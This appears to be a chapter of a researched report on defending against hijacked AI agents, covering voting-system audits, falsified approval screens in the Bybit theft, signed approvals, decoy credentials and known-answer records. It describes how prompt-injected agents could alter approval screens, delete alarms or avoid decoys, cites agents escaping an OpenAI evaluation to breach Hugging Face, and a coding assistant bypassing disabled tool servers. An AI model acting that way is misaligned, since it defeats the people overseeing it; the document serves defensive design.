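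Version 2.0 of the US voluntary guidelines for voting systems, adopted in 2021, includes the principle. But Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Declaration of Software Independence* that the original wording sets no limit on false alarms, so it would allow a system that rejects every result. They also argue that the principle makes sense only for a particular set of checks. Whether a system meets it may depend on whether officials can afford an expensive test.

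Jamroga and colleagues mathematically define a weaker and a stronger version of the requirement. In the weaker one, software that can produce a wrong result must fail the check in at least one possible run of the election. In the stronger one, it must fail in every run that produces a wrong result. A device whose misprints are caught only when voters happen to look could meet the weaker version but not the stronger one.

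Appel and colleagues object that even an observant voter can't prove what happened. The device has usually cleared its screen by the time the ballot comes out. Even if the screen still showed the choices, malicious software could change them to match the paper. Voters can't film themselves either, because that would break ballot secrecy and is illegal in most places. A poll worker who hears a complaint can't tell whether the machine changed the vote, the voter made a mistake or the voter is lying. The voters may be unsure too. In Bernhard and colleagues' experiment, five of the 44 people who reported a discrepancy in the exit survey thought they might have caused it themselves.

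Appel and colleagues give an example in which a device alters 5% of ballots, 10% of voters check carefully, and half of those whose ballots were altered notice the change. Only 0.25% of voters, or 1 in 400, would ask for a new ballot. The attacker would still shift the margin by about 9.5 percentage points (the paper gives 9.75). If officials cancelled every election in which 1 voter in 400 complained, a small group of dishonest voters could get any election cancelled.

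They therefore propose two further requirements. A system is contestable if, whenever its software causes a wrong result, public evidence can show that the result is untrustworthy. It is defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence that a correct result is correct. Hand-marked ballots can meet both requirements if officials store them securely and audit them. Ballot-marking devices meet neither, because only the voter has evidence of a misprint.

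Rivest had already considered misprints that leave no tangible proof and treated them as acceptable if someone could detect and report them. This addresses what the definition means, but it doesn't explain what officials should do with the reports.

Wallach offers a more practical answer, the live audit. During the election, auditors go to randomly chosen devices, vote according to a prepared script and keep the printed ballots out of the ballot box. Anyone can inspect the script, so a mismatch is evidence against the machine that doesn't depend on a voter's word. If the devices alter ballots at random, the chance of catching a misprint follows the same formula as for a random sample of spreadsheet cells. With 1% of ballots altered, 300 tests give a 95% chance of detection, whether the election has 10,000 ballots or a million. But an attacker can change the result of a close election by altering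 fewer ballots, which makes detection harder. In the earlier example with a 0.5% margin, the attacker misprinted about 0.27% of ballots. Against that attack, 300 tests would give only a 55% chance of detection, and reaching 95% would take about 1,100.

Altered ballots are even harder to catch in small contests. Wallach's example is Baytown, a city in a Texas county where about 1.2 million people voted. If an attacker altered 400 ballots in a close Baytown contest, 300 tests spread across the county would have only a 10% chance of finding one. Wallach suggests sending extra auditors to places with important local contests or unusually many replacement ballots. Auditors also have to vote like ordinary people, at ordinary speeds, or the software could detect them and print their ballots correctly.

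Appel and colleagues consider the number of tests needed impractical. They add that a successful test would show that a machine had cheated but not who should have won. Wallach agrees that nobody can recover the original votes and proposes rerunning the election under emergency laws, as officials might after a hurricane. Live audits therefore do much to solve the problem of proving that a machine cheated, at least in large elections, but they can't correct the result.

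### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful lesson is to write down the intended result before an agent starts work. For the €4,800 printing invoice, the company could record the supplier, the agreed amount and the account number from its supplier register. The agent must not be able to edit this record, and the information in it must come from a source the attacker doesn't control. That rules out a plan written by a hijacked agent, or an account number that a clerk copied from a forged invoice.

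Companies can check payments more thoroughly than voters can check ballots, because payments don't have to be secret. A program can compare every payment with the record and hold any that differ, so the check doesn't depend on a tired person deciding to look. The company can also keep a time-stamped copy of the original instruction, so a clerk who finds a mismatch can show both the instruction and the payment to a manager or the bank, which a voter can't do with a ballot.

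Where a person still has to check, the experiments support asking them a specific question just before the action takes effect, with the reference record alongside. A general warning at the start of the day would probably do little. But each voter answered the question once, while a clerk might answer it hundreds of times a week. The benefit could fade with repetition, since people who had already answered 50 or more of a coding agent's permission prompts had a low catch rate.

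A reference record is harder to write for open-ended work than for a ballot. A ballot has a fixed set of choices, so a short list can describe the right result completely. Someone who asks an agent for a market report or a new program can't specify every correct sentence or line of code in advance. They can still record limits, such as which files the agent may change, who may receive the results and how much it may spend. Software can enforce those limits, but an agent that stays within them can still write a false sentence.

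Users also change their minds partway through a task. If a user asks for a different supplier and nobody updates the record, the comparison will raise a false alarm. The update has to come from the user, because an agent that can edit the record could make it match a corrupted result.

The alarm condition doesn't hold for most attacks on agents. Someone who wants to steal a close election may have to get altered ballots past hundreds of voters. Even at a catch rate of 6.6%, at least one voter will almost certainly notice. A thief may need only one fraudulent payment, which would get through about 93% of the time at the same catch rate. Counting complaints can reveal an agent that makes the same small error thousands of times, but it comes too late to stop a single large transfer.

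A reference record also protects only what someone compares with it. The voter who had checked the screen had the right choices in mind, but the scanner would count the paper. For a payment, the equivalent of the paper is the instruction the bank will carry out. A clerk who compares the record with a falsified screen will find that everything matches, even if the instruction has been altered.

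## Approving from a falsified screen: the Bybit and Binance thefts

In February 2025, employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer and gave thieves control of a wallet that held about $1.5 billion. Several people had to sign, and all of their screens showed the transfer they expected. The falsified program was an ordinary web application, but a hijacked AI agent that controls an approval screen could deceive people in the same way.

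### What Bybit's employees saw and signed

Exchanges keep some of their funds in cold wallets, which are offline, and move money to internet-connected hot wallets as needed. The cold wallet in the Bybit theft held ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. A smart contract, a program that runs on the network's public ledger, released the wallet's funds only after several people had signed. Bybit's staff prepared and signed transfers through Safe{Wallet}, a web application from an outside provider.

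Bybit (2025) reported detecting unauthorised activity on 21 February, during a scheduled transfer from a cold wallet to a hot wallet. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. Zhou said all the signers saw the correct destination and transaction data, and the web address was Safe{Wallet}'s own.

NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the signers were in fact approving a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet's smart contract. The attackers could then take everything in the wallet, regardless of the amount shown on the screen. Coinspeaker's *Bybit’s Ethereum Cold Wallet Hacked in $1.46B Breach* lists the stolen assets as 401,347 ether, worth $1.12 billion, and three related tokens. Estimates of the total loss range from $1.4 billion to just over $1.5 billion.

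A week after the theft, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that the attack had come through the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer. Coinspeaker instead described the false screen as an imitation of the Safe{Wallet} site. A careful signer might have noticed the wrong web address on an imitation site, but the signers checked the address and it was right, which probably reassured them. According to NCC Group, the application also worked normally until Bybit was about to carry out a transaction from its cold wallet, so earlier use would not have exposed the problem.

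The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for a North Korean operation, but does not discuss the approvals. The account of what the signers saw comes mainly from Zhou, who was one of them and so had a personal interest in it, but the forensic evidence supports him.

### Why more signatures did not help

The security company Sygnia found the malicious code on every computer Bybit had used to start and sign the transaction, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. All the computers had loaded the same altered application, so this was a common-cause failure.

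Requiring several signatures is a good defence against one stolen key or one dishonest employee, but it does little against a false display that every signer relies on. Adding ten more signers would have made almost no extra work for the attackers, because they would all have seen the same screen.

Talking to one another might not have helped the signers either. If they had compared screens over the phone, the details would have matched. If they had asked the hot wallet team whether it expected a transfer, the team would have said yes, because one was scheduled. Both checks would have confirmed only what the signers meant to do, which the attackers had not changed.

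Likewise, if a clerk and two managers all approve the €4,800 printing invoice in an application that the assistant can alter, their three approvals depend on a single source of evidence.

### What could have revealed the difference

Bybit's signers also had hardware wallets, small devices that hold a key and sign transactions with it. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. The device had to receive the real transaction to sign it, so it had information that the website did not show.

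Still, the signers may not have found it easy to understand. A hardware wallet may show a complex transaction as a string of code, and a person who can't interpret the code has to trust the website or refuse to sign. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation called the difficulty of verifying transactions an "ecosystem-wide challenge" and promised to lead work on it.

Separate software could have translated the transaction into ordinary language, making it obvious that the request changed who controlled the wallet instead of transferring money. Bybit could also have run the transaction on a copy of the ledger first and listed what changed, much as the Caper system does with a coding agent's commands.

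Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) report in *The Bybit Incident* that a monitoring system from their company, Check Point, identified the transaction as a critical attack in real time. The system monitors the public ledger, so its alert came after the signers had approved. They are describing their own company's product and give no false alarm rate. Still, their report suggests that software could recognise the transaction as abnormal without seeing Bybit's screens. A similar test before the final signature might have stopped the theft.

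### An approval screen the agent cannot alter

The first design rule is to generate the approval screen from the action itself, on a device that the agent can't write to. Suppose the payment assistant sends the printing firm's payment to the company's bank. The bank holds the payment and sends the details it received to an approval app on the clerk's phone. If the assistant's summary shows the firm's usual account but the instruction contains a different one, the phone shows the account in the instruction. This also helps if a tampered payment tool changes the account number after the assistant has filled in the form, because the phone shows what the tool sent to the bank.

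The screen on which the clerk approves has to be outside the assistant's control. If the clerk approves on the bank's website in a browser that the assistant operates, the assistant may be able to change what the clerk sees. The same applies to a phone on which the assistant can control other apps.

The screen should also show the amount, the destination and the effect in words the clerk understands. For the invoice, it might read "Pay €4,800 once to Northern Print, account ending 4417". The effect matters most when a request does more than move money. If a request would let the assistant make future payments without approval, the screen should show this prominently and never make it look like an ordinary payment. The software should refuse any request it can't translate, because approval of unreadable code is almost no evidence of what the clerk wanted.

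This costs money and time. The company has to provide devices, replace lost ones and train people to use them. Someone also has to write a plain description for every type of action, and new types of action have to wait until that is done. Payments are relatively easy to describe because they have a few fixed fields, but a change to a large program can't be described as briefly and completely.

The device can have faults of its own. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes a flaw in the built-in software of Coldcard, a hardware wallet. The manufacturer, Coinkite, had reviewed the software with AI tools that missed the flaw, and attackers stole more than $100 million in bitcoin. Using a separate device means trusting its maker instead of the agent, which helps only if the device is simpler or better protected than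 the agent.

If a forged invoice has misled the assistant, the phone will accurately show the wrong account, so the clerk still needs a reference record to compare it with. People also have to read the screen carefully, but in Anthropic's test most people approved a dangerous command that was in plain view.

### An approval that fits only one action

An approval should be valid only for the exact action the person saw. Otherwise, a compromised assistant could show the clerk a correct payment, get it approved and then submit a different one.

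A digital signature can prevent this. The process for the printing invoice would be:

1. The clerk's device displays the amount, currency, account number and payment date, along with a number that the bank will accept only once.
2. When the clerk approves, the device uses a secret key to calculate a signature from all of those details.
3. The bank checks the signature against the payment it is about to make.
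4. If any detail has changed, the signature doesn't match and the bank refuses the payment.

If the assistant changed €4,800 to €48,000 after the approval, it would need a new signature. The single-use number also prevents it from submitting the same approved payment twice. The secret key must stay on the device, because an assistant that could use it could approve its own payments.

The Bybit theft shows why this rule isn't enough without an accurate display. Blockchain signatures already apply to exact data. The signers' approvals were valid for the transaction that the attackers had substituted, so the system carried it out even though the signers had not seen it.

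Approving one specific action can also authorise many later ones. Bybit's signers approved a single change of control over the wallet, and the attackers could then empty it without further approval from them. A company should therefore treat changes to permissions, approval limits and supplier accounts as more dangerous than most payments, even though these changes don't immediately move money.

The main drawback is repeated work. If the printing firm corrects its invoice by €20, the clerk has to approve the payment again. A company that pays 300 invoices at once can attach one approval to the complete list, but the clerk then has to examine 300 lines or trust a total, which would match even if every account number were wrong. Broader approvals, such as permission to pay a supplier up to €5,000 a month, save time but let the assistant choose the details within those limits.

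### Confirmation by a second route

For a large or unusual payment, the clerk can call the supplier on a number the company already had. A number from the invoice or the assistant isn't safe to use, because an attacker could have supplied it. An incoming call from someone claiming to be the supplier doesn't verify the payment either.

The clerk should also ask the supplier to read out the account number, and compare it with the one on the approval device. This would catch a forged change of account that the device displays accurately. If the clerk only asks "Did you send us an invoice for €4,800?", the supplier may honestly say yes even if an attacker has changed the account number.

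Calls are too slow for every payment, but a simple calculation can help a company decide when to make one. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *q* the probability that a call would reveal the fraud, *A* the amount and *c* the cost of the call. If the company could not recover stolen money, a call is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *A* > *c*.

Suppose a ten-minute call costs €10 in staff time and reveals 90% of frauds. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary payments is fraudulent, a call pays for itself only above

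€10 / (0.001 × 0.9) = €11,111.

Now suppose that 1 in 50 payments to a newly changed account is fraudulent. The threshold falls to

€10 / (0.02 × 0.9) = €556.

With these figures, the €4,800 invoice would need a call only if the account had changed. Software outside the assistant should compare the account with the supplier register and decide whether a call is needed, because a hijacked assistant could report that nothing had changed.

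An attacker who knows the threshold can split a large payment into smaller ones, so the company should also count the total paid to each account over a day or week. Some suppliers won't answer the phone, so payments to them will be late. A call also can't stop fraud by a supplier's own employee who gives a false account number. For small payments that nobody confirms, a spending limit at the bank at least caps the loss.

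Some services leave such limits to their users. In August 2026, the exchange Binance launched Agent OS, which lets AI agents trade on customers' accounts. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) notes that Agent OS has no built-in loss limits, but that users can set limits on a subaccount, a separate part of their account.

### The Binance theft and the missing record of an approval

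On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. Condon (2026), in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, reports that the FBI blamed the group behind the Bybit theft. One of Binance's AI tools was involved, but the published accounts don't describe a falsified approval screen.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, said an attacker had apparently used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach one of the company's services and submit unauthorised withdrawals. Binance had found no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company later found "additional points of breach" and that the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went.

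*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the fuller findings that Binance published on 3 November. The attackers had spent five months gaining access to employees' computers. On 20 October, they used one of these computers and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to send instructions to the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.

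These reports don't explain how the attackers hijacked the AI tool. They may have put hostile instructions in material it read (prompt injection), or they may have used the tool with an employee's access. The theft is therefore evidence that an internal AI tool can help an intruder reach other systems, but not that prompt injection caused the loss.

It is also unclear whether a person had to approve the transfers before they went through. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the transfers bypassed Binance's usual withdrawal process. That process may include human approval for large amounts, but none of these reports mentions anyone who approved, refused or could have seen the transfers. The theft therefore can't be counted as a failure of human review or used as evidence of how often reviewers notice a false transaction. Binance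 plans to invite outside experts to examine the incident, who may settle the question.

The bypass still matters for checkpoint design, because an approval in the usual process protects nothing if the signing service accepts instructions that arrive another way. The service that carries out the action has to require a valid approval every time. For the payment assistant, the bank must refuse any payment without a signature from the clerk's device. If the assistant's login is enough to make the bank pay, a hijacked assistant can skip the clerk.

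Approval also has to come before the money moves. Five of Binance's hot wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, another cryptocurrency, in four minutes. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or blocked about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, or 45%.

An exchange can't ask a person to approve every customer's withdrawal, but its signing service could release money automatically up to an hourly limit and hold the rest for approval. A lower limit would reduce how much thieves could take before anyone intervened, but would delay more honest customers on busy days. No one who can send instructions to the service could be allowed to change the limit.

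The nine days between the takeover of the developers' systems and the theft were another chance to stop it. According to EconoTimes, the attackers found an access token on one of the developers' devices that let them install software on Binance's systems. A company can also leave a fake token for intruders to find, and raise an alarm when someone tries to use it.

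## Decoy credentials and canary records as alarms

A canary is a fake token left for intruders to find. Most canaries are decoy credentials, which are passwords or keys that look real but give access to nothing of value. Unlike an approval screen, a decoy doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, but it raises an alarm only if an intruder or a compromised AI tries to use it.

### How a fake credential raises an alarm

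The software company Grafana Labs caught an intruder this way in April 2025. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes what happened:

1. The company had planted fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, among the passwords and keys stored with its code on GitHub. Some covered the whole organisation and others a single project, so an alarm would show where an intruder had got in.
2. An intruder exploited a faulty automated workflow and copied the stored keys.
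3. The intruder ran TruffleHog, a program that checks whether keys work. To check the fake key, TruffleHog had to send it to AWS.
4. Thinkst, the company that supplied the decoys, was monitoring the AWS accounts behind them and immediately sent an alert to Grafana Labs' staff chat.
5. The security team identified the entry point from the alert and contained the intrusion within minutes.

The intruder also deleted traces of the attack from GitHub. This could not cancel the alarm, which came from a separate service.

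For the payment assistant, the company could put a fake bank login in a folder that the assistant can open but doesn't need. The bank or a monitoring service would phone a named employee after any attempt to use the login. The assistant must not be able to see the list of decoys, change the monitoring or handle the alert. If the alert came by email, a hijacked assistant that sorts the company's email could delete it or summarise it as a routine notice.

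An AI system that nobody has hijacked can also delay an alarm. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) discusses an incident in which AI agents escaped from an OpenAI evaluation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It quotes Hugging Face's admission that the company lost "precious time" because its AI security system underrated an alert and did not call the staff on duty. A decoy alarm sent through the same system could have been delayed in the same way, though nothing suggests that this alert came from a decoy.

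Some decoys raise an alarm when someone reads them, and others only when someone uses them. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, warns that a fake file designed to contact its owner when opened may fail to do so if the intruder reads it offline.

### Other tripwires

Unlike canaries, other tripwires monitor ordinary activity and raise an alarm when, for example, too much data goes out. A known-answer record is a planted input whose correct output the company knows in advance, so the company can use it to detect corrupted work rather than forbidden access.

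| Signal | What raises the alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | Someone opens or uses a planted item | Harm done through the assistant's normal access |
| Limit on outgoing data | The total passes a threshold | Leaks that stay below the threshold |
| List of approved destinations | A payment or message goes somewhere else | Harm that uses an approved destination |
| Known-answer record | The output for a planted input is wrong | Corruption that affects only other inputs |

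In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested two alarms on 50 conversations in which an agent gave away secrets in small pieces over 20 turns. A canary detector, which looked for decoy credentials in the agent's output, caught 6% of them, probably because a complete decoy seldom appeared in any one message. A monitor that kept a running estimate of how much secret information had leaked, and raised an alarm when the estimate reached a limit, caught 90%. It missed conversations in which the leaks came early and the exchange ended before the total reached the limit. The researchers call these results preliminary because the test was small and they wrote it themselves. In a separate test on single-turn attacks, the canary detector alone caught 30%, with a false alarm rate that rounded to zero.

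*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested fake tools, fake credentials and a list of approved values together. The tests sent prompt injections to four AI models doing simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The approved list raised 458 alarms and the fake tools raised 82. According to the paper, the fake credentials raised none in the standard tests because the agents never browsed the files containing them. However, one sentence in the paper about the Llama 3.3 model contradicts this. The fake credentials did catch attacks designed to steal credentials.

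The paper's main result is that the system caught 91–100% of successful attacks on two OpenAI models. This is hard to interpret because the paper lists 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini in one place and none in another. The more informative alarm counts suggest that a company worried about wrong payments should begin with the approved list, since a hijacked agent can redirect money without touching a decoy. But an attacker who sends data to an approved contact gets past all three defences.

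### Known-answer records in an invoice workflow

Suppose the company wants to test whether the payment assistant still processes invoices correctly. It could proceed as follows:

1. An employee writes a test invoice for €1,240 in the name of Northern Print, the printing firm, with an invoice number that the firm doesn't use.
2. The employee records the correct payee, amount, account number and due date where the assistant can't read them.
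3. The test invoice arrives in the usual inbox among genuine ones, and the assistant prepares the payment.
4. Software outside the assistant's control recognises the invoice number, holds the payment and compares every field with the recorded answer.
5. If a field is wrong, the software alerts the finance manager directly and holds the assistant's other payments.

This would expose the false memory that the printing firm had changed banks, because the assistant would apply it to the test invoice too. If the software makes its comparison after the payment tool has acted, the test can also expose a tool that changes account numbers. The test would probably miss a prompt injection in one genuine invoice if the assistant handles each invoice separately. It would also miss a false memory about another supplier, so the company should vary the supplier on the test invoices.

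For account numbers, comparing every payment with the supplier register is a better check. Known-answer records are more useful where the company has no separate record of the right answer, such as the amount on a scanned invoice. If a fault corrupts 5% of invoices at random, the chance that 20 test invoices reveal it is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64%.

With 60 test invoices, the chance rises to 95%. The calculation is the same as for a random sample, but nobody has to look up the right answers afterwards.

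The tests have to look like ordinary work. If every test invoice has the same layout, a compromised assistant could process the tests correctly and corrupt the real ones. The company also has to keep the tests out of its accounts, and if the hold on payment fails, it will pay for work that nobody did.

A planted record can also expose deliberate misuse. *WiP* describes an experiment in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly sending customers to a private lender. When fake loan requests made up 20% of the list, which is a high share, the researchers detected all the loans the students diverted. Organisations also use planted tests on human reviewers, most notably in airport screening.

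### The chance that an intruder picks a decoy

Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for the chance that decoy credentials expose an intruder. Let *m* be the number of real credentials the intruder can see, *k* the number of decoys, and β the miss rate, here the share of decoy uses that the monitoring fails to report. If the intruder picks one credential at random, then

chance of detection = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β).

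With one real credential, four decoys and a miss rate of 5%, this gives

4/5 × 0.95 = 0.76, or 76%.

Each added decoy helps less than the one before. Nine would raise the chance to 85.5% and 99 to about 94%, but no number could raise it above 95%. An intruder who tries every credential, as TruffleHog does, is almost certain to use a decoy. But the intruder may try the real one first, so the alarm can come too late to prevent harm.

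If the intruder can recognise the real credential, the chance of detection falls to nearly zero, however many decoys there are. A settings file might reveal it by showing which login the payment tool uses. If half of intruders could find this out, the average chance of detection would be 38%. A hijacked assistant that uses the real login every day doesn't have to guess. Chauhan and Revankar avoid this problem by keeping the working credentials in the software that runs the tools, so the text the agent reads never identifies them.

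Some agents can recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites one that correctly identified decoy systems in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19% without them. Decoys that match a company's own naming habits are probably harder to spot. In a test in *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026), simulated scanners flagged 39% of generic decoys and 13% of tailored ones. The paper also reports that the tailored decoys were 100% convincing to humans, but that score comes from a formula, and no people judged the decoys.

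### Decoys on and beside the path

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether decoys stop AI agents that attack a system or only detect them. The target was a mock database whose developer debug page leaked a real access key. The agent's goal was to export the protected records.

In an exploratory run, the decoys were beside the path to the real key. They included a fake backup file with a decoy key and a fake internal service. In both sessions that included decoys, the agent ignored them, took the real key from the debug page and exported the records in six requests.

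For the main test, Ghifiardi put the decoy key on the debug page itself, where the real one had been. The system automatically cut off any client that used the decoy. The table shows the results of 60 sessions, 20 with each version of the page.

| What the debug page did | Agent exported the records | System cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing, because it was closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
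| Supplied a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Decoys prevented no more exports than closing the leak did, but closing the leak left none to prevent, so the test could not have shown a further effect. The decoy did add detection, because the closed page stopped the agent without identifying it as an attacker. In the one session that was not cut off, the agent read the decoy page but then tried a key that the system didn't recognise.

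These results come from a single target and two small models (4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters), so more capable agents may behave differently. Tracebit's *Context bomb canaries and AI posture* reports 951 attacks by leading AI models on a live AWS environment. Tracebit, which sells decoys, designed the test. Of the agents that gained administrator control, 95.9% touched a decoy before their first critical action. Telling agents that there might be decoys reduced full compromises from 20% to 3%, so decoys may deter some attacks as well as detect them.

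Both studies used agents whose task was to break in. An office assistant that follows a hidden instruction to change an account number may never look for a password. To catch it, a company needs an approved list, a reference record or a known-answer record.

### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

The usual argument for decoys is that legitimate users have no reason to touch them. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, applies this argument to decoy tools with names such as "admin_shell" and claims "one hundred percent precision", meaning that every alarm is real. The evidence for the detector is 20 software tests, which check whether it recognises mentions of the decoy tools and calls to them. They don't measure how often a well-behaved agent calls one.

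Ghifiardi found a false alarm in an exploratory run with several agents, which shows that decoy keys do not have perfect precision. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debug page, used the decoy key it found there and lost its access. In a later run with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the decoy and did not use it. Two runs are too few to establish a false alarm rate.

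Thinkst's *One for all the models out there* (2026) describes a decoy that appears in an ordinary coding assistant's settings as an outside tool server. When the assistant found that such servers were disabled, it read the address from the settings file and wrote its own commands to contact the decoy. Thinkst presents this as an advantage, because the trap still works when the servers are disabled. But the same behavior could lead an assistant doing honest work to set off the alarm.

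Rassul and Rashid measured false alarms and found none in 485 ordinary runs with one model. Their 95% confidence interval still allows a rate of up to 0.79%. Suppose 1% of runs are compromised and the alarm catches 76% of them. At a false alarm rate of 0.79%, the share of alarms that are real would be

(0.01 × 0.76) / (0.01 × 0.76 + 0.99 × 0.0079) = 0.49, or 49%.

Seeing no false alarms in 485 runs is therefore compatible with half of all alarms being false. The runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than 485 different tasks would be.

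Rassul and Rashid reduced the risk of accidental use by giving their fake tools obviously malicious names, such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server". Such names should also make the decoys easier to recognise, but agents still called fake tools 87 times when the injected text warned them that a tool was a trap. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be more careful.

A company can also tell its own agents to avoid the decoys. Tracebit offers this for approved coding agents, which otherwise set off alarms as they read through a company's systems. But a hijacked agent can use the same information to avoid them. The better solution is to find out what an agent usually opens in its normal work and put the decoys elsewhere.

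### What silence is worth

A decoy that has raised no alarm is also evidence, and its value depends on the catch rate. Suppose a company runs 10,000 assistants and 1% of them, or 100, are compromised. If decoys catch 76% of compromises, 24 compromised assistants remain silent alongside the 9,900 sound ones. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that a silent assistant is compromised is

24 / (24 + 9,900) = 0.0024, or about 0.24%.

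With a catch rate of 10%, 90 compromised assistants remain silent, and the chance is

90 / (90 + 9,900) = 0.009, or about 0.9%.

If the better alarm stays silent, the chance that the AI is compromised falls to about a quarter of what it was, while silence from the weaker one barely changes it.

The catch rate here has to cover every kind of compromise, including those that never involve a credential. A decoy's silence is no evidence against a compromise that only redirects payments. If half of all compromises are of this kind, a decoy that catches 76% of the others catches 38% overall, and its silence lowers the chance of compromise only to 0.62%.

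Silence can also mean that the alarm is broken. If there is a 20% chance that the monitoring has stopped working, the catch rate falls from 76% to 61%, and the chance of compromise after silence rises from 0.24% to 0.39%. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran a trial of decoys and similar tools with 121 organisations. It found that badly configured tools may miss threats and create a false sense of security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. Grafana Labs recommends setting off a few decoys after installing them to check that the alert arrives.

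A second month without an alarm is less reassuring than the first. A compromised assistant that had no reason to use the decoy in March will probably have none in April, so the company can't lower its estimate of the chance of compromise by the same proportion each month.

### How people respond to the alarm

The evidence on how people respond to decoy alarms comes mostly from companies' accounts of their own incidents. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) says the April alarm came on a Saturday and the security team quickly began to investigate. Employees had also set off decoys by accident before the company announced them. The security team asked those employees why they had opened the credentials, then closed the alarms as harmless. Asking works less well with an AI agent, because a hijacked agent can give an innocent explanation, so a responder needs to check the explanation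 against records the agent can't edit.

A decoy alarm shows that someone has touched one credential, but people still have to find out what else the intruder has taken. In May 2026, Grafana Labs detected another intrusion, responded immediately and replaced many access tokens. It missed one, and the attackers used it to get in. The company doesn't attribute this detection to a decoy, but the same thing could happen after a decoy alarm.

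False alarms also slowed people down in an experiment with ordinary security alarms. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 people judged whether simulated alarms about suspicious logins were real. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86% were. The second group took about 40% longer but did not catch a significantly different share of the real alarms. A median of 33% of their reports were correct, compared with 80% in the first group.

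That drop could have come from the higher share of false alarms alone, without people's judgement getting worse. On average, the first group reported about 78% of real alarms and judged 75% of all alarms correctly, which implies that it reported about 28% of false ones. At those rates, about 31% of the second group's reports would have been correct, given its 7 real and 43 false alarms. Its actual median was 33%. The experiment took less than an hour, so it can't show what months of false alarms would do.

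A security team could easily miss decoy alarms among its other alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks. A company should therefore send decoy alarms straight to the person on duty instead of adding them to the general queue.

Software can also limit the damage before anyone responds to the alarm. Ghifiardi connected a decoy server to a system that blocks a client for 15 minutes. In one test, the system refused the attacker's request for the records within about 0.3 seconds of the attacker starting to log in to the decoy, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. A temporary block suits an alarm that is usually but not always right, because a mistaken block does little harm. For the payment assistant, a short hold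 on outgoing payments would rarely harm a supplier. The hold should last until a person has investigated, because a hijacked assistant could otherwise wait 15 minutes and try again.

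## Showing reviewers where information came from

A provenance display shows where information came from. Unlike a decoy, it protects people only if someone reads it. Banks once relied on two simple signs of this kind to help customers recognise their real websites, and a 2007 experiment tested what customers did when the signs disappeared.

### When a sign of safety disappears

Browsers marked a secure connection with "https" in the address bar and a small lock icon. Some banks also had each customer choose a personal image, which the real site displayed above the password box. They told customers not to log in if the image was missing, because a fake site would not normally know which image to show.

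Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to log in four times and look up details such as the date of their last statement. The first login was normal. At the second, the signs of a secure connection were missing. At the third, the customer's personal image was replaced by a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. At the fourth, a full-page browser warning advised customers not to continue. Software on the laptop made these changes, while the real connection to the bank stayed secure.

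Of the 67 customers, 28 used their own accounts. The other 39 played a role with a test account, and 20 of them read that their character worried about security. The table shows how many people entered the password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers left out anyone whose behaviour they couldn't confirm.

| What the customer saw | Everyone | People using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
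| No secure-connection signs | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No personal image either | 58 of 60 (97%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| A full-page warning | 30 of 57 (53%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The warning stopped far more people than the missing signs did. But everyone encountered the changes in the same order, so some people may already have been suspicious when they saw the warning.

People were also more careful with their own accounts than with invented ones. Participants in the Anthropic and HAT-Lab experiments had nothing of their own at stake, and may have been less careful as a result.

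Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argued that the experiment exaggerated how often people ignore security indicators. Participants were mostly students in a university classroom who had a list of banking tasks to finish, and the researchers would not answer questions about the tasks. Refusing to log in meant failing the task. The study also lost its most cautious recruits, since three refused to sign the consent form over privacy and five said they had forgotten their login details, which may have been an excuse. A reviewer of the original paper replied that forgetting a password is common, and that people's failure to understand the risk was a finding rather than a flaw in the method.

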